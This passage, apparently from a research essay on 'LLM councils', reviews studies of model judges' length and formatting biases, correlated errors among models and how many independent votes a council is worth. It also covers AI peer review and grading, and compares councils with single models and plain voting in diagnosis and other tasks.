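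Reviews written by models are alike too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares human and AI reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2026 and finds that the AI reviewers agreed too much, about the same paper and across different papers. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that conference reviews of the same paper now overlap more in content as well as wording. The overlap also grew among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. Reviewers may be using models in ways that leave no trace in the text, but the study can't establish the cause.

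Reviewers who share a taste can decide which style of answer goes forward, even though they don't edit the answers. This effect should be strongest where the program discards low-ranked answers, as LLM-Blender does, or where the chair has instructions to favour high-ranked ones. It should be weaker in Karpathy's version, where the chair reads every answer in full.

The chair is the only model that rewrites anything, so its style can replace the others' in the reply, however different the four first answers are. The chair can also narrow the content, as when the council built by Wu, Li and colleagues lost about half of the points that only one candidate had made.

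### Do model judges prefer long answers and bullet points?

In its guidance on model judges, Google warns that they can favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar and formatting, as Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Recent measurements support the warning about formatting more clearly than the one about length.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They contrast this with studies from 2023 that reported much larger effects. But Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, found clear preferences in some of the same models. Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro and Llama preferred the longer answer (+0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one (−0.12),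 and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04).

The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in much more than length. A judge that likes long answers to some questions and short answers to others could have a correlation near zero. Soumik paired answers with expanded versions of themselves, which makes a preference for length easier to see. But the judges weren't simply counting words. When Soumik cut an answer short, all five models picked the complete one 88–100% of the time.

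Layout mattered more than length. Soumik's judges mostly preferred answers in Markdown (a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points) to plain prose. This preference ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the models, while the position effect was never above 0.04. These five judges are older than the best current models, so the exact values may not apply to a council built today.

The experiments on conference papers suggest that models also favour model-written style. AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after a model rewrote them, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* attributes the increase to stylistic changes. A council member that writes in this style could therefore rank higher without giving more accurate answers. This is an inference, because the AI reviewers scored whole papers rather than ranking short answers.

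Karpathy's disagreement with his council over the book chapters could be an example of such a taste. VentureBeat suggests that the models may share a bias towards verbosity, formatting or a confident tone. Karpathy called GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and Gemini's output "condensed and processed". The reporter, not Karpathy, wrote that he "preferred" Gemini.

The anecdote can't establish such a bias. The council and Karpathy can both be right, since an answer with more ideas often needs more words. GPT-5.1 may also have benefited from being first in the published order. To separate these explanations, someone would have to shuffle the answers and cut them to the same length before the models ranked them.

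### Measuring whether the chair writes everything in one voice

No published study seems to have measured whether the three stages together make style more uniform. A person who asks a four-model council sees one style instead of four, but the same would be true if a program picked a member at random. Some councils also impose a format on purpose. Misaghi and colleagues made every member and the chair use the same template, so the similarity of their answers isn't evidence of the models' own habits.

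A useful experiment would give the council several hundred varied questions and save the text at every stage. Researchers would record each text's length, number of headings and bullet points, average sentence length, and how often expressions of doubt appear. They would then measure how much these features vary between questions at each stage. If the members answer a factual question in two lines and a request for advice in two pages, but the chair always writes one page, the synthesis has made the answers more alike.

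To find the cause, the researchers would have to change one stage at a time:

- Each member would take a turn as chair, with the same answers and reviews. If a program can tell from the final text who chaired but not who the members were, the chair's voice has replaced theirs.
- The chair would write once with the reviews and once without them (direct fusion). A difference between the two would show what the reviews add.
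- A neutral model would prepare a long, formatted version and a short, plain version of every answer, with the same facts in both. If the reviewers rank the formatted versions higher, their taste is helping to select the style.

The researchers would need to measure content separately, because a chair can use the same layout for different facts or word the same facts differently. They could list the claims in each text and count how many remain after the chair's synthesis. To assess judgement, they would need questions with known answers, so that they could check whether the chair's conclusion is correct or a common mistake.

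### Condorcet's jury theorem

If three of four members give the same explanation, most readers will trust it more than if only one did. Condorcet gave the classic reason in his 1785 jury theorem, which concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is right. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty.

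For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five 83.7% and a majority of nine 90.1%. But by the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. So on a question about which most models have the same misconception, adding members makes a wrong majority more likely.

Independence is the harder condition for models to meet. They learn from much of the same text, and their mistakes often coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more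 errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. This is a problem for councils, which usually consist of the strongest models from different companies.

### How many independent votes is a council worth?

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough answer. Suppose n reviewers each estimate the quality of an answer, their errors are equally large, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average, a measure of how far it tends to stray, is:

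variance of the average = variance of one reviewer × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With independent reviewers, r is 0 and the variance falls to 1/n of a single reviewer's. The number of independent reviewers who would give an equally precise average is therefore:

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eight reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.28 count as about 2.7 independent reviewers, or 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.28). Four count as about 2.2, so the second four add only about half a vote. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 3.6 here, however many reviewers join.

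The correlation has to be between the reviewers' errors, not their votes. Two reviewers who are always right also always vote alike, so a high correlation between votes can mean that the reviewers are good, that they share errors, or both.

Kohli applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the three main tests, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from a hundred people, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

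| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points | 2.48 |

The nine judges were equivalent to little more than two independent judges. On MNLI, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine. Human annotators, measured in the same way, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every test, although Kohli could identify it only by knowing the right answers.

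Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than divided ones, but less reliable than the theorem implies. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. On the other 681 items, the majority was right about 63% of the time.

"Wrong" is a loose term here, because the right answer is the majority human opinion about sentences that people sometimes read differently. Kohli deliberately included many such sentences. When all nine judges disagreed with a narrow human majority, their reading may have been just as defensible. But the effective number was also about 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, so the result doesn't depend only on ambiguous sentences.

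### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Models could also fail together just because some questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that this explains most joint failures. Across 27,842 test questions, the median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After a further adjustment for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was close to zero (−0.018). In a new test of ten models, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

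This seems to contradict Kohli, who could attribute only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to difficulty, but the two define difficulty differently. Kohli called an item hard if people disagreed about it. Zinner used an item-response model, a statistical method that normally infers a question's difficulty from how many test-takers get it wrong. Here the test-takers are the language models. If most of them believe that the red pigment is in the leaf all summer, the maple question will count as hard, even though people who know trees might find it easy, and the shared misconception will not show up in the correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty.

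Zinner's result is therefore good evidence against a hidden link between particular models beyond the shared difficulty of the questions. It is weaker evidence that a council can correct itself, because if all four members miss a question, the council's reply will be wrong whether the question was hard or the members shared a mistaken belief.

The distinction affects the choice of members. When Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed, the groups bore almost no relation to which companies had made the models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, so the evidence is mixed, but neither study supports measuring independence by counting companies. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Four reviewers would be equivalent to 2.7 independent ones if every pair had the lowest correlation, and to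 1.4 if every pair had the highest.

The prompt can also make models fail together. Zinner found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent. A council usually sends the same text to all its members, so a contradictory question can make them all fail.

Better ways of counting votes can recover only part of the loss. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This makes sense if two of four reviewers are near-copies, because their shared opinion would otherwise count twice. But no weighting can help on a question where all four are wrong. Kohli tried two established methods, one of which weights judges by their accuracy, and they recovered at most 11% of the loss even when they could use the right answers. Kohli also reports, from earlier work, that a newer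 method that models the correlations directly has reduced errors by up to 25%.

### Eight models review 1,404 papers

The largest test of agreement among model reviewers comes from scientific peer review, whose stages resemble a council's. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models went through independent review, the authors' rebuttal, a discussion and a decision by an area chair, who weighs a paper's reviews. The researchers compared the results at each stage with what human reviewers and chairs had recorded.

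Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. Adding models helped much less than adding people would have. All eight models together scored the papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Their pooled reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

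The range of 2.4 to 3.0 measures something different from the 2.7 given by the formula above, although the numbers are close. The formula gives the equivalent number of hypothetical reviewers with independent errors. Wei and colleagues compared the models with real people, whose errors are also correlated to some degree. For illustration, if models and people were equally good individually, with error correlations of 0.40 among the models and 0.15 among the people, eight models would be worth 2.1 independent reviewers but about 2.6 human ones. The human equivalent also depends on how good each model is, which the formula does not include.

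Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that the AI reviewers' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but didn't match human ratings any better. Errors the reviewers shared lasted through the rebuttal and discussion and into the area chair's decision.

Wei and colleagues then tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. A remedy may have achieved one without the other, but a council needs both, because more disagreement does not help if the reviewers judge less well.

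In another part of the study, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them agreed with the rejection when they read the human reviews.

The difference between 11.2% and 5.8% probably overstates how much worse the models' reviews were. The conference made its decision after reading the human reviews, so anyone who reads them has a better chance of guessing that decision. The conference can also be wrong. Human opinion is the standard throughout, and the models get no credit in the main count of missed weaknesses for valid problems that only they noticed.

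The results from independent review and from the area chair are the most relevant to Karpathy's council. His reviewers never read one another's reviews, so they can't converge through discussion. But they can start with the same errors, so the chair may read four reviews that repeat one mistake.

### Finding problems is different from voting on them

Shared errors do less harm when the reviewers are searching for problems. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but the systems together found 93. Litvak concludes that combining the systems' findings helps a great deal because their errors are only partly correlated.

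This conflicts with Wei and colleagues less than it seems, because one reviewer who notices an error is enough in a search but may count for very little in an average or a majority vote. The tasks also differ, since a planted error is definitely there, while many of the weaknesses in a conference review are opinions, such as whether an idea is new enough. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some of the systems may have found more errors by objecting to more things. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Models may share a difficulty in noticing missing information, which could also explain some of the weaknesses that the eight conference reviewers missed.

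In a council, the chair would have to keep a discovery that only one reviewer made. If it treats the reviews as votes, it loses most of the benefit that Litvak found.

Reviewers can also differ widely in severity and still share errors. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 articles that leading journals had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all 200. The models' detection rates for planted flaws ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. Differences in strictness add little information about which paper is better, and they disappear when reviewers rank papers instead of scoring them.

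Agreement seems most trustworthy on narrow questions of fact. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of models judged whether reviews of scientific papers had spotted particular planted errors. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions on a single astrophysics paper without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel credited a review that the researcher would not have. One person checking decisions on one paper is weak evidence about panels in general, but all five errors were in the same direction, as shared errors would be.

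### What happens when graders read one another

In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe a council of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 that graded the oral exams of 36 students at New York University in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Each model scored every student from 0 to 4 on five aspects, such as framing the problem and designing experiments. It then read the other two assessments and had to change its scores or defend them with evidence from the transcript. Claude, as chair, read both rounds and wrote the final grade and feedback.

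In the autumn, Gemini's first scores averaged 16.3 out of 20, GPT-5's averaged 13.7 and Claude's averaged 13.0. All three graders agreed exactly on 29% of individual marks. After they read one another's assessments, exact agreement rose to 74%. In the spring, it rose from 49% to 86%.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that anchoring, the pull towards a number just seen, could have caused this convergence. They think persuasion is more likely, partly because the most lenient model moved furthest and partly because the models cited evidence for their changes. On one exam, one model lowered the student's score after another pointed out that the student never worked through the project's second-order effects.

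The first of these reasons is weak, because a grader that simply moves towards the others' average will also move furthest if it starts furthest away. If each grader in the autumn had moved 45% of the way towards the average of the other two, whatever their arguments, Gemini would have fallen by 1.3 points, Claude would have risen by 0.9 and GPT-5 by 0.4. The actual changes were a fall of 1.3 and rises of 0.9 and 0.3. The averages therefore fit mechanical compromise almost perfectly, but real persuasion could also have produced them.

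The cited evidence is a better argument, but a model can adopt a score first and then find a quotation to support it. A clearer test would show the graders false peer scores with unconvincing reasons. Graders that respond to arguments should keep their original scores, while anchored graders should move towards the false ones. Another version could show the peers' reasons without the scores.

Discussion also left some differences between the graders. In the autumn, Gemini's marks were on average 3.25 points higher than Claude's before discussion and 1.08 points higher after it. In the spring, the gap shrank from 1.97 points to 0.38. After discussion, Claude and GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly. Leaving Gemini out would have raised the measured agreement further, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it because a lenient grader makes the stricter ones justify their deductions. That is a sensible reason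 to accept some disagreement. Agreement is also a poor target because a council could reach it perfectly by using the same model three times.

Claude was both a strict grader and the chair, which could have pulled the final grades down. On average, the chair's grade was within half a point of the mean of the three revised scores, and it was not consistently higher or lower. This suggests that the chair mostly averaged the scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos did not repeat the grading with a different chair, so they can't tell whether another model would have done the same.

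Wei and colleagues' study compared the models' scores with human ratings, an outside standard that the convergence figures for these exams lack. In that study, too, reading the other reviews made the models' scores more alike, but no closer to the human ratings. The first scores are a better guide than the revised ones to which exams are hard to grade, because the graders gave only the first scores independently.

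### How should a user read a split?

If agreement can mislead, disagreement can be harmless. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often a panel would appear divided even if it met all of Condorcet's conditions. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers are on each side, since a lone dissenter may just have made a mistake. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, then:

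chance of a split = 1 − q^(K−1) × (K × p + q) − p^(K−1) × (K × q + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that the panel is unanimous or nearly unanimous on the wrong side and on the right side, respectively. Four advisers who are each right 80% of the time split two against two on 15% of questions. A panel of 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time is far more reliable, and its majority is almost certain to be right (above 99.999%), yet the user sees a split about 61% of the time.

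As a panel grows, the chance of a correct majority and the chance of a split both approach 100%. When the advisers' accuracy is 80% or more, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. At lower accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely, from 14 advisers onwards at 70% accuracy and from 6 at 60%. A panel can split and still have a correct majority, so frequent splits don't mean that the majority is usually wrong.

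A narrow majority is also less likely to be right than a wide one, so users are right to trust it less. With 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Under these assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides, so a vote of eight to six is evidence exactly as strong as a vote of two to nil.

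Correlated errors change how a user should interpret both splits and unanimity. In Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, advisers with correlated errors split less often than independent ones and were more often unanimous and wrong. They call an unexplained shortage of splits a "dissent deficit". A shortage is a warning sign only if easy questions and differences in accuracy don't explain it, because good advisers also agree on easy questions.

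The calculation applies to questions with two possible answers, but a council's members usually write several paragraphs and may agree on some points and not others. Karpathy's program lets the user open the four first answers and look for disagreements. A user who sees only the chair's reply cannot adjust for a narrow majority unless the chair mentions it.

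## Does a council answer better than one model or a simpler method?

The answer depends on the comparison. Studies use three baselines, and a council can beat one of them and lose to another.

The pooled baseline is the average result of the members working alone, which is what a user would get on average by picking a member at random for each question. The best-member baseline is the result of the strongest member working alone. An equal-budget baseline gives a simpler method as much computing as the council uses. Karpathy's council makes nine calls for one reply, so it could be compared with a single model that answers nine times and returns its most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency.

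A gain over the pooled baseline has two parts:

council − average member = (council − best member) + (best member − average member)

Only the first part requires the members to work together, because a user can get the second by identifying the strongest member and asking only that one.

The best-member baseline is slightly biased against councils, because researchers usually identify the best member after seeing the results. If four equally good models each answer 100 questions, one of them will probably come out ahead by luck. A user who must choose a model in advance may choose a weaker one, so a council that only matches its best member can still be useful.

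### A hundred eye-care cases

Misaghi and colleagues tested Karpathy's three stages, with their own prompts for the members and the chair, on 100 written cases of eye disease. Five ophthalmologists had created the cases for an earlier study, and each case came with the correct diagnosis and an explanation that covered treatment. The experiment had three councils:

- Flagship: Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.
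- Fast: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2.
- Open-source: GLM 4.7, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged every answer against the reference diagnosis and explanation. It marked whether the main diagnosis was right and whether following the answer could harm a patient, for example by recommending an unsafe treatment or omitting an urgent step.

| Measure and council | Average member | Best member | Council |
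|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, flagship | 90.8% | 95.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 95.0% |
| Correct diagnosis, fast | 86.5% | 95.0% (GPT-5.2) | 96.0% |
| Correct diagnosis, open-source | 83.2% | 92.0% (Kimi K2) | 91.0% |
| Harmful answer, flagship | 22.5% | 7.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 10.0% |
| Harmful answer, fast | 31.8% | 9.0% (GPT-5.2) | 16.0% |
| Harmful answer, open-source | 38.5% | 28.0% (Kimi K2) | 22.0% |

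All three councils did better than their average member on both accuracy and harm, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The least certain result is the flagship council's gain in accuracy, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 8.05 points. For harm, the reduction is at least 8 points throughout every interval.

The gain in accuracy almost disappears when each council is compared with its best member instead of its average member. The fast council, for example, was 9.5 points more accurate than its average member, but GPT-5.2 alone was 8.5 points above that average. The three councils differed from their best members by 0, +1 and −1 cases out of 100. The results therefore don't show that the councils diagnosed cases better than their best members did alone.

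GPT-5.2 avoided harm better than its own council, by 7 points (95% interval 1.28 to 12.72). In eight cases GPT-5.2's answer was safe and the council's was harmful, while the reverse happened once. GPT-5.2 Pro also did better than its council, but by only three cases, which could be chance.

A likely reason is that GPT-5.2's treatment plans were the most complete to begin with, so combining them with the others' could make them worse. The judge rated its plan complete in 85% of cases, compared with 34% to 60% for the other three members and 75% for the council. The format allowed exactly five steps, so when the chair took a step from a weaker plan, it often had to drop or shorten one of GPT-5.2's. Misaghi and colleagues likewise suggest that deliberation may dilute a strong answer when the other members are weaker.

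### Do councils leave out more?

Misaghi and colleagues found that omissions alone accounted for 60.4% of the harmful answers from councils, compared with 44.5% of those from individual models. They suggest that the councils may discard findings that only some members mention, even when these matter to the patient.

These percentages are shares of the harmful answers only, and councils gave harmful answers less often than their members did, in 48 of 300 cases (16%) against 371 of 1,200 (31%). Among all answers, 13% of the councils' and 24% of the members' contained a harmful omission, while 6% of the councils' and 17% of the members' contained a harmful recommendation. Answers with both kinds of harm count towards both figures. The councils reduced both kinds, but harmful recommendations fell by a larger proportion.

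### How far can the grading be trusted?

Misaghi and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, grade all 1,500 answers again. The two judges agreed closely on whether a diagnosis was right (a kappa of 0.856, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less about harm (0.599) and much less about whether a treatment plan was complete (0.351), so the evidence that GPT-5.2 did better is stronger than the evidence for why.

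The second judge was stricter about harm but also found that every council did better than its average member, and that GPT-5.2 was safer than the fast council, with harm rates of 13% and 21%. Favouritism towards a judge's own company can't easily explain GPT-5.2's lower rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had also rated it above the fast council, and had given Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the worst harm rate of all twelve models.

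With o4-mini as the judge, the open-source council lost its advantage over its best member, GLM 4.7. The council's answers were judged harmful in 36% of cases and GLM 4.7's in 32%. Both judges are themselves models, and people did little to check their verdicts.

The study didn't test a council without the ranking stage, so it can't show whether the reviews contributed anything. The chair might have done equally well with only the four answers, or improved just by looking at the case a second time on its own. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) points out that when a stronger model corrects a weaker one's work, the improvement may come from solving the problem afresh. This explanation is plausible here because Misaghi and colleagues chose the member with the highest Chatbot Arena ranking as chair. They could have tested it by asking the chair to answer each case twice without seeing the other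 members' work.

### One model in five roles

Thorne and colleagues got a much less favourable result with the same three stages. They took six real applications to the UK's funding body for engineering and physical sciences and planted 42 kinds of flaw, such as an inflated budget, a missing team member or an unexplained abbreviation. GPT-OSS-20B then reviewed the altered applications in three ways: in a single pass over the whole text, section by section, and as a council of five personas.

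Three other models decided by majority vote whether each review noticed the planted flaw. A clear mention scored 1, a partial mention 0.5 and a miss 0. In a check of 50 verdicts, two of the three judges agreed with a person every time.

| Method | Detection score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Council of personas | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Section by section | 0.29 | 0.50 |

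Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. The rest is noise, which appears when the same method scores the same application differently on a repeat review. The council's reliability was 0.11, so nearly nine-tenths of the variation in its scores was noise.

Reading in sections helped most with flaws that are easy to overlook in a long document. This method clearly identified 71 of 233 flaws in the expected impact of the research, compared with 10 of 236 for the single pass and 7 of 170 for the council. The full prompt often exceeded 30,000 tokens, and Thorne and colleagues argue that models reason less well over such long texts. All five of the council's personas received the full text, so each had the same handicap.

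The reviewers and the chair did not see the full application, so they were unlikely to find a flaw that all five personas had missed. They might also leave out a flaw that only the Cost Analyst had noticed, because Thorne and colleagues designed the chair to give less weight to unusual comments that ranked low.

The tone of the reviews is consistent with such a loss. Thorne and colleagues split the reviews of two applications into separate claims and found that 22.2% of the council's claims were negative, against 41.7% for the single pass and 48.1% for the section-by-section review. An even smaller share of the human experts' claims was negative (17.4%), so a mild review isn't necessarily a bad one, though it is at a disadvantage in a test of finding faults.

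The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the council. Thorne and colleagues tested three levels of reasoning effort, but at the highest level they stopped the council's run after a quarter of the work because it was too slow. The detection results cover 1,896 council reviews and 2,667 single-pass reviews, so the council's average probably includes fewer of its most thorough reviews.

More importantly, this experiment tests only whether new instructions, reviews and a synthesis help GPT-OSS-20B use information it already contains, since personas can't add information that the model lacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on personas for variety, but weak evidence against mixing different models.

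The personas may even have done harm. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested personas on 23 small open models that debated in groups of three. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics and 7.3 points on commonsense questions. Making the personas as different as possible recovered some of the loss, so the problem seems to be the roles themselves rather than their variety. These personas were odd (one was a Zen master who spoke in riddles), and more ordinary roles, such as a cost analyst, might do less harm.

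### Doctors from different companies

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a mix of models from different vendors, which the grant council lacked. Three model "doctors" spoke in turn, each reading everything said so far and revising its list of possible diagnoses. A supervisor, also a model, led the conversation, gave feedback and wrote the final list. There was no anonymised ranking, so this setup is closer to a debate with a chair than to Karpathy's council.

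Yuan and colleagues tested a mixed team of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as teams made up of three copies of one model. They used 498 rare-disease cases from three RareBench sets and 165 difficult case reports from DiagnosisArena.

The mixed team's main advantage on RareBench was a better list. The correct disease was among its ten suggestions in 61.4% of cases, compared with 56.4% for Gemini, the best single model. Its first suggestion was only slightly better than Gemini's. It was right in four more of the 40 cases in one set and three more of 88 in another, but in about two fewer of the 370 in the largest set. (The paper's combined figures, 39.3% against 37.6%, show a slightly larger lead than these sets add up to.)

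The mixed team also beat all three same-model teams on RareBench. This comparison is more informative than the one with a single answer, because every team could talk for up to 13 turns. Three copies of Gemini put the right disease first less often than one Gemini did (36.6% against 37.6%), so more discussion didn't guarantee a better result. Using different models did seem to help. The benefit was largest where the models' correct answers overlapped least, as one would expect if it came from knowledge that only some of them had.

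The results on DiagnosisArena are harder to interpret:

| Model | First diagnosis right, alone | First diagnosis right, team of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.1% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4% | 32.7% |

The mixed team scored 36.4%, one case more than the team of o4-minis. Yuan and colleagues say the weaker models contributed insights that a uniformly strong team would have missed. But o4-mini supervised every team, and all the teams scored close to o4-mini alone. The Gemini and Claude teams may have improved so much mainly because o4-mini, a better diagnostician, wrote their final lists.

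Yuan and colleagues used the smallest RareBench set, which has 40 cases, to check how much the choice of supervisor mattered. The mixed team's first diagnosis was right in 40.0% to 42.5% of cases, whichever of the three models supervised, compared with 30.0% for Gemini alone. This supports their view that the mixture itself helped, although each case counts for 2.5 percentage points. The supervisor still mattered a great deal to a weak team. The accuracy of three o4-mini doctors rose from 15.0% to 32.5% when Gemini replaced o4-mini as supervisor.

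o4-mini was again the main grader, though it also acted as one of the doctors and as the supervisor. The mixed team also came first on RareBench, with 23.0% against Gemini's 21.4%, when a separate program scored the answers only by matching disease names. Bias in o4-mini's grading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result there.

Discussion can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, a risk that independent answers avoid. Yuan and colleagues describe a "consensus trap", in which one doctor starts with the right diagnosis and gradually gives it up as the majority agrees on a wrong one. Outside the smallest set, in roughly 7% to 14% of cases, the mixed team missed a diagnosis that a strong single model or same-model team had found. More often, the mixed team found a diagnosis that the others had missed.

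### Debate against a plain vote

If most of the benefit comes from the members' first answers, a program could just pick the most common one. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by comparing a debate with a vote, using nine answers for each. In the debate, three copies of a model each answered in three rounds. In the vote, the same model answered nine times independently, and the most frequent answer won.

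Averaged over 23 models and four tests, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate tied with voting on three tests and scored 2.3 points lower on commonsense questions. A study that compared debate only with a single answer would have shown a clear improvement.

Mixing the models didn't change this. Eighty teams of three different models debated, and each team was compared with a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate won only 83 of the 320 comparisons, and in the typical comparison the two methods tied. Exchanging answers can correct mistakes, since the mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, but voting among nine fresh answers helped at least as much.

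Almost all of the improvement came from the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat. This mildly supports Karpathy's design, in which the models read one another's answers only once. But the models in his design never revise their answers, so the chair would have to make any corrections.

Other comparisons also found little or no advantage for debate over simpler methods. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly on average, because losses on some questions offset most of the gains on others. *The Cost of Consensus* compared debate among copies of one model with having each copy reread and correct only its own work. On a set of hard exam questions, self-correction did at least as well as debate for all three models tested. Both methods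 beat a single attempt, so the models could improve their answers without seeing those of other copies.

A technical error can make debate look worse than it is in such comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues found that some long debates had exceeded the amount of text the models could read, without any warning. After they fixed this, debate's deficit of 1.8 points shrank to roughly zero. A council's chair also reads a lot of text, so experimenters need to check that none of it gets cut off.

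A council that beats its members may still lose to other methods. In *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025*, Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu (2025) had five small models discuss whether tweets contained scientific claims, references to studies or mentions of scientific entities such as universities. A sixth model chaired the discussion, and the members then voted. On 137 practice tweets, the council scored 0.863 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect), while its best member scored 0.739. In the competition, on 240 new tweets, the council came first for references to studies but eighth and ninth out of ten on the other two tasks. The researchers had used the practice tweets to choose the method, which may have inflated its score on them. They also didn't report the score of a plain vote among the five models' first answers, so the benefit of the discussion is unknown.

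### Picking an answer by blind ranking

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports the worst result for anonymised ranking. Five small models answered 270 questions, and each method chose one of the five answers to return. In the simple baseline, GPT-4o read all five and picked the best. In anonymised ranking, GPT-4o-mini ranked the answers, shown in shuffled order, and the method returned the top-ranked one. The baseline had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for a structured debate and 3.2% for anonymised ranking.

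These numbers are weak evidence about peer ranking. One model did all the ranking, so there were no peers to balance its opinions, and no chair wrote a new answer. The two methods also used different judges, and the baseline used the stronger one. Above all, GPT-4o both picked the baseline's answers and graded the results, so it would often have preferred the answer it had already chosen. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts only 68.4% of the time, and Haiku had written one of the five answers.

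Kaushal and Singh suggest that hiding the models' names removed useful information about which models are reliable. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they didn't run the same ranking with the names showing.

### Taking the ranking stage away

The closest thing to a test of Karpathy's review stage is a small experiment by the blogger Krishnan (2026), described in *LLM councils show groupthink*. Krishnan gave models 16 open-ended tasks, half on strategy and half on writing. In one method, another model blended the members' answers into a final version. A second method used llm-council, with its reviews and chair, and a third picked one answer and returned it unchanged.

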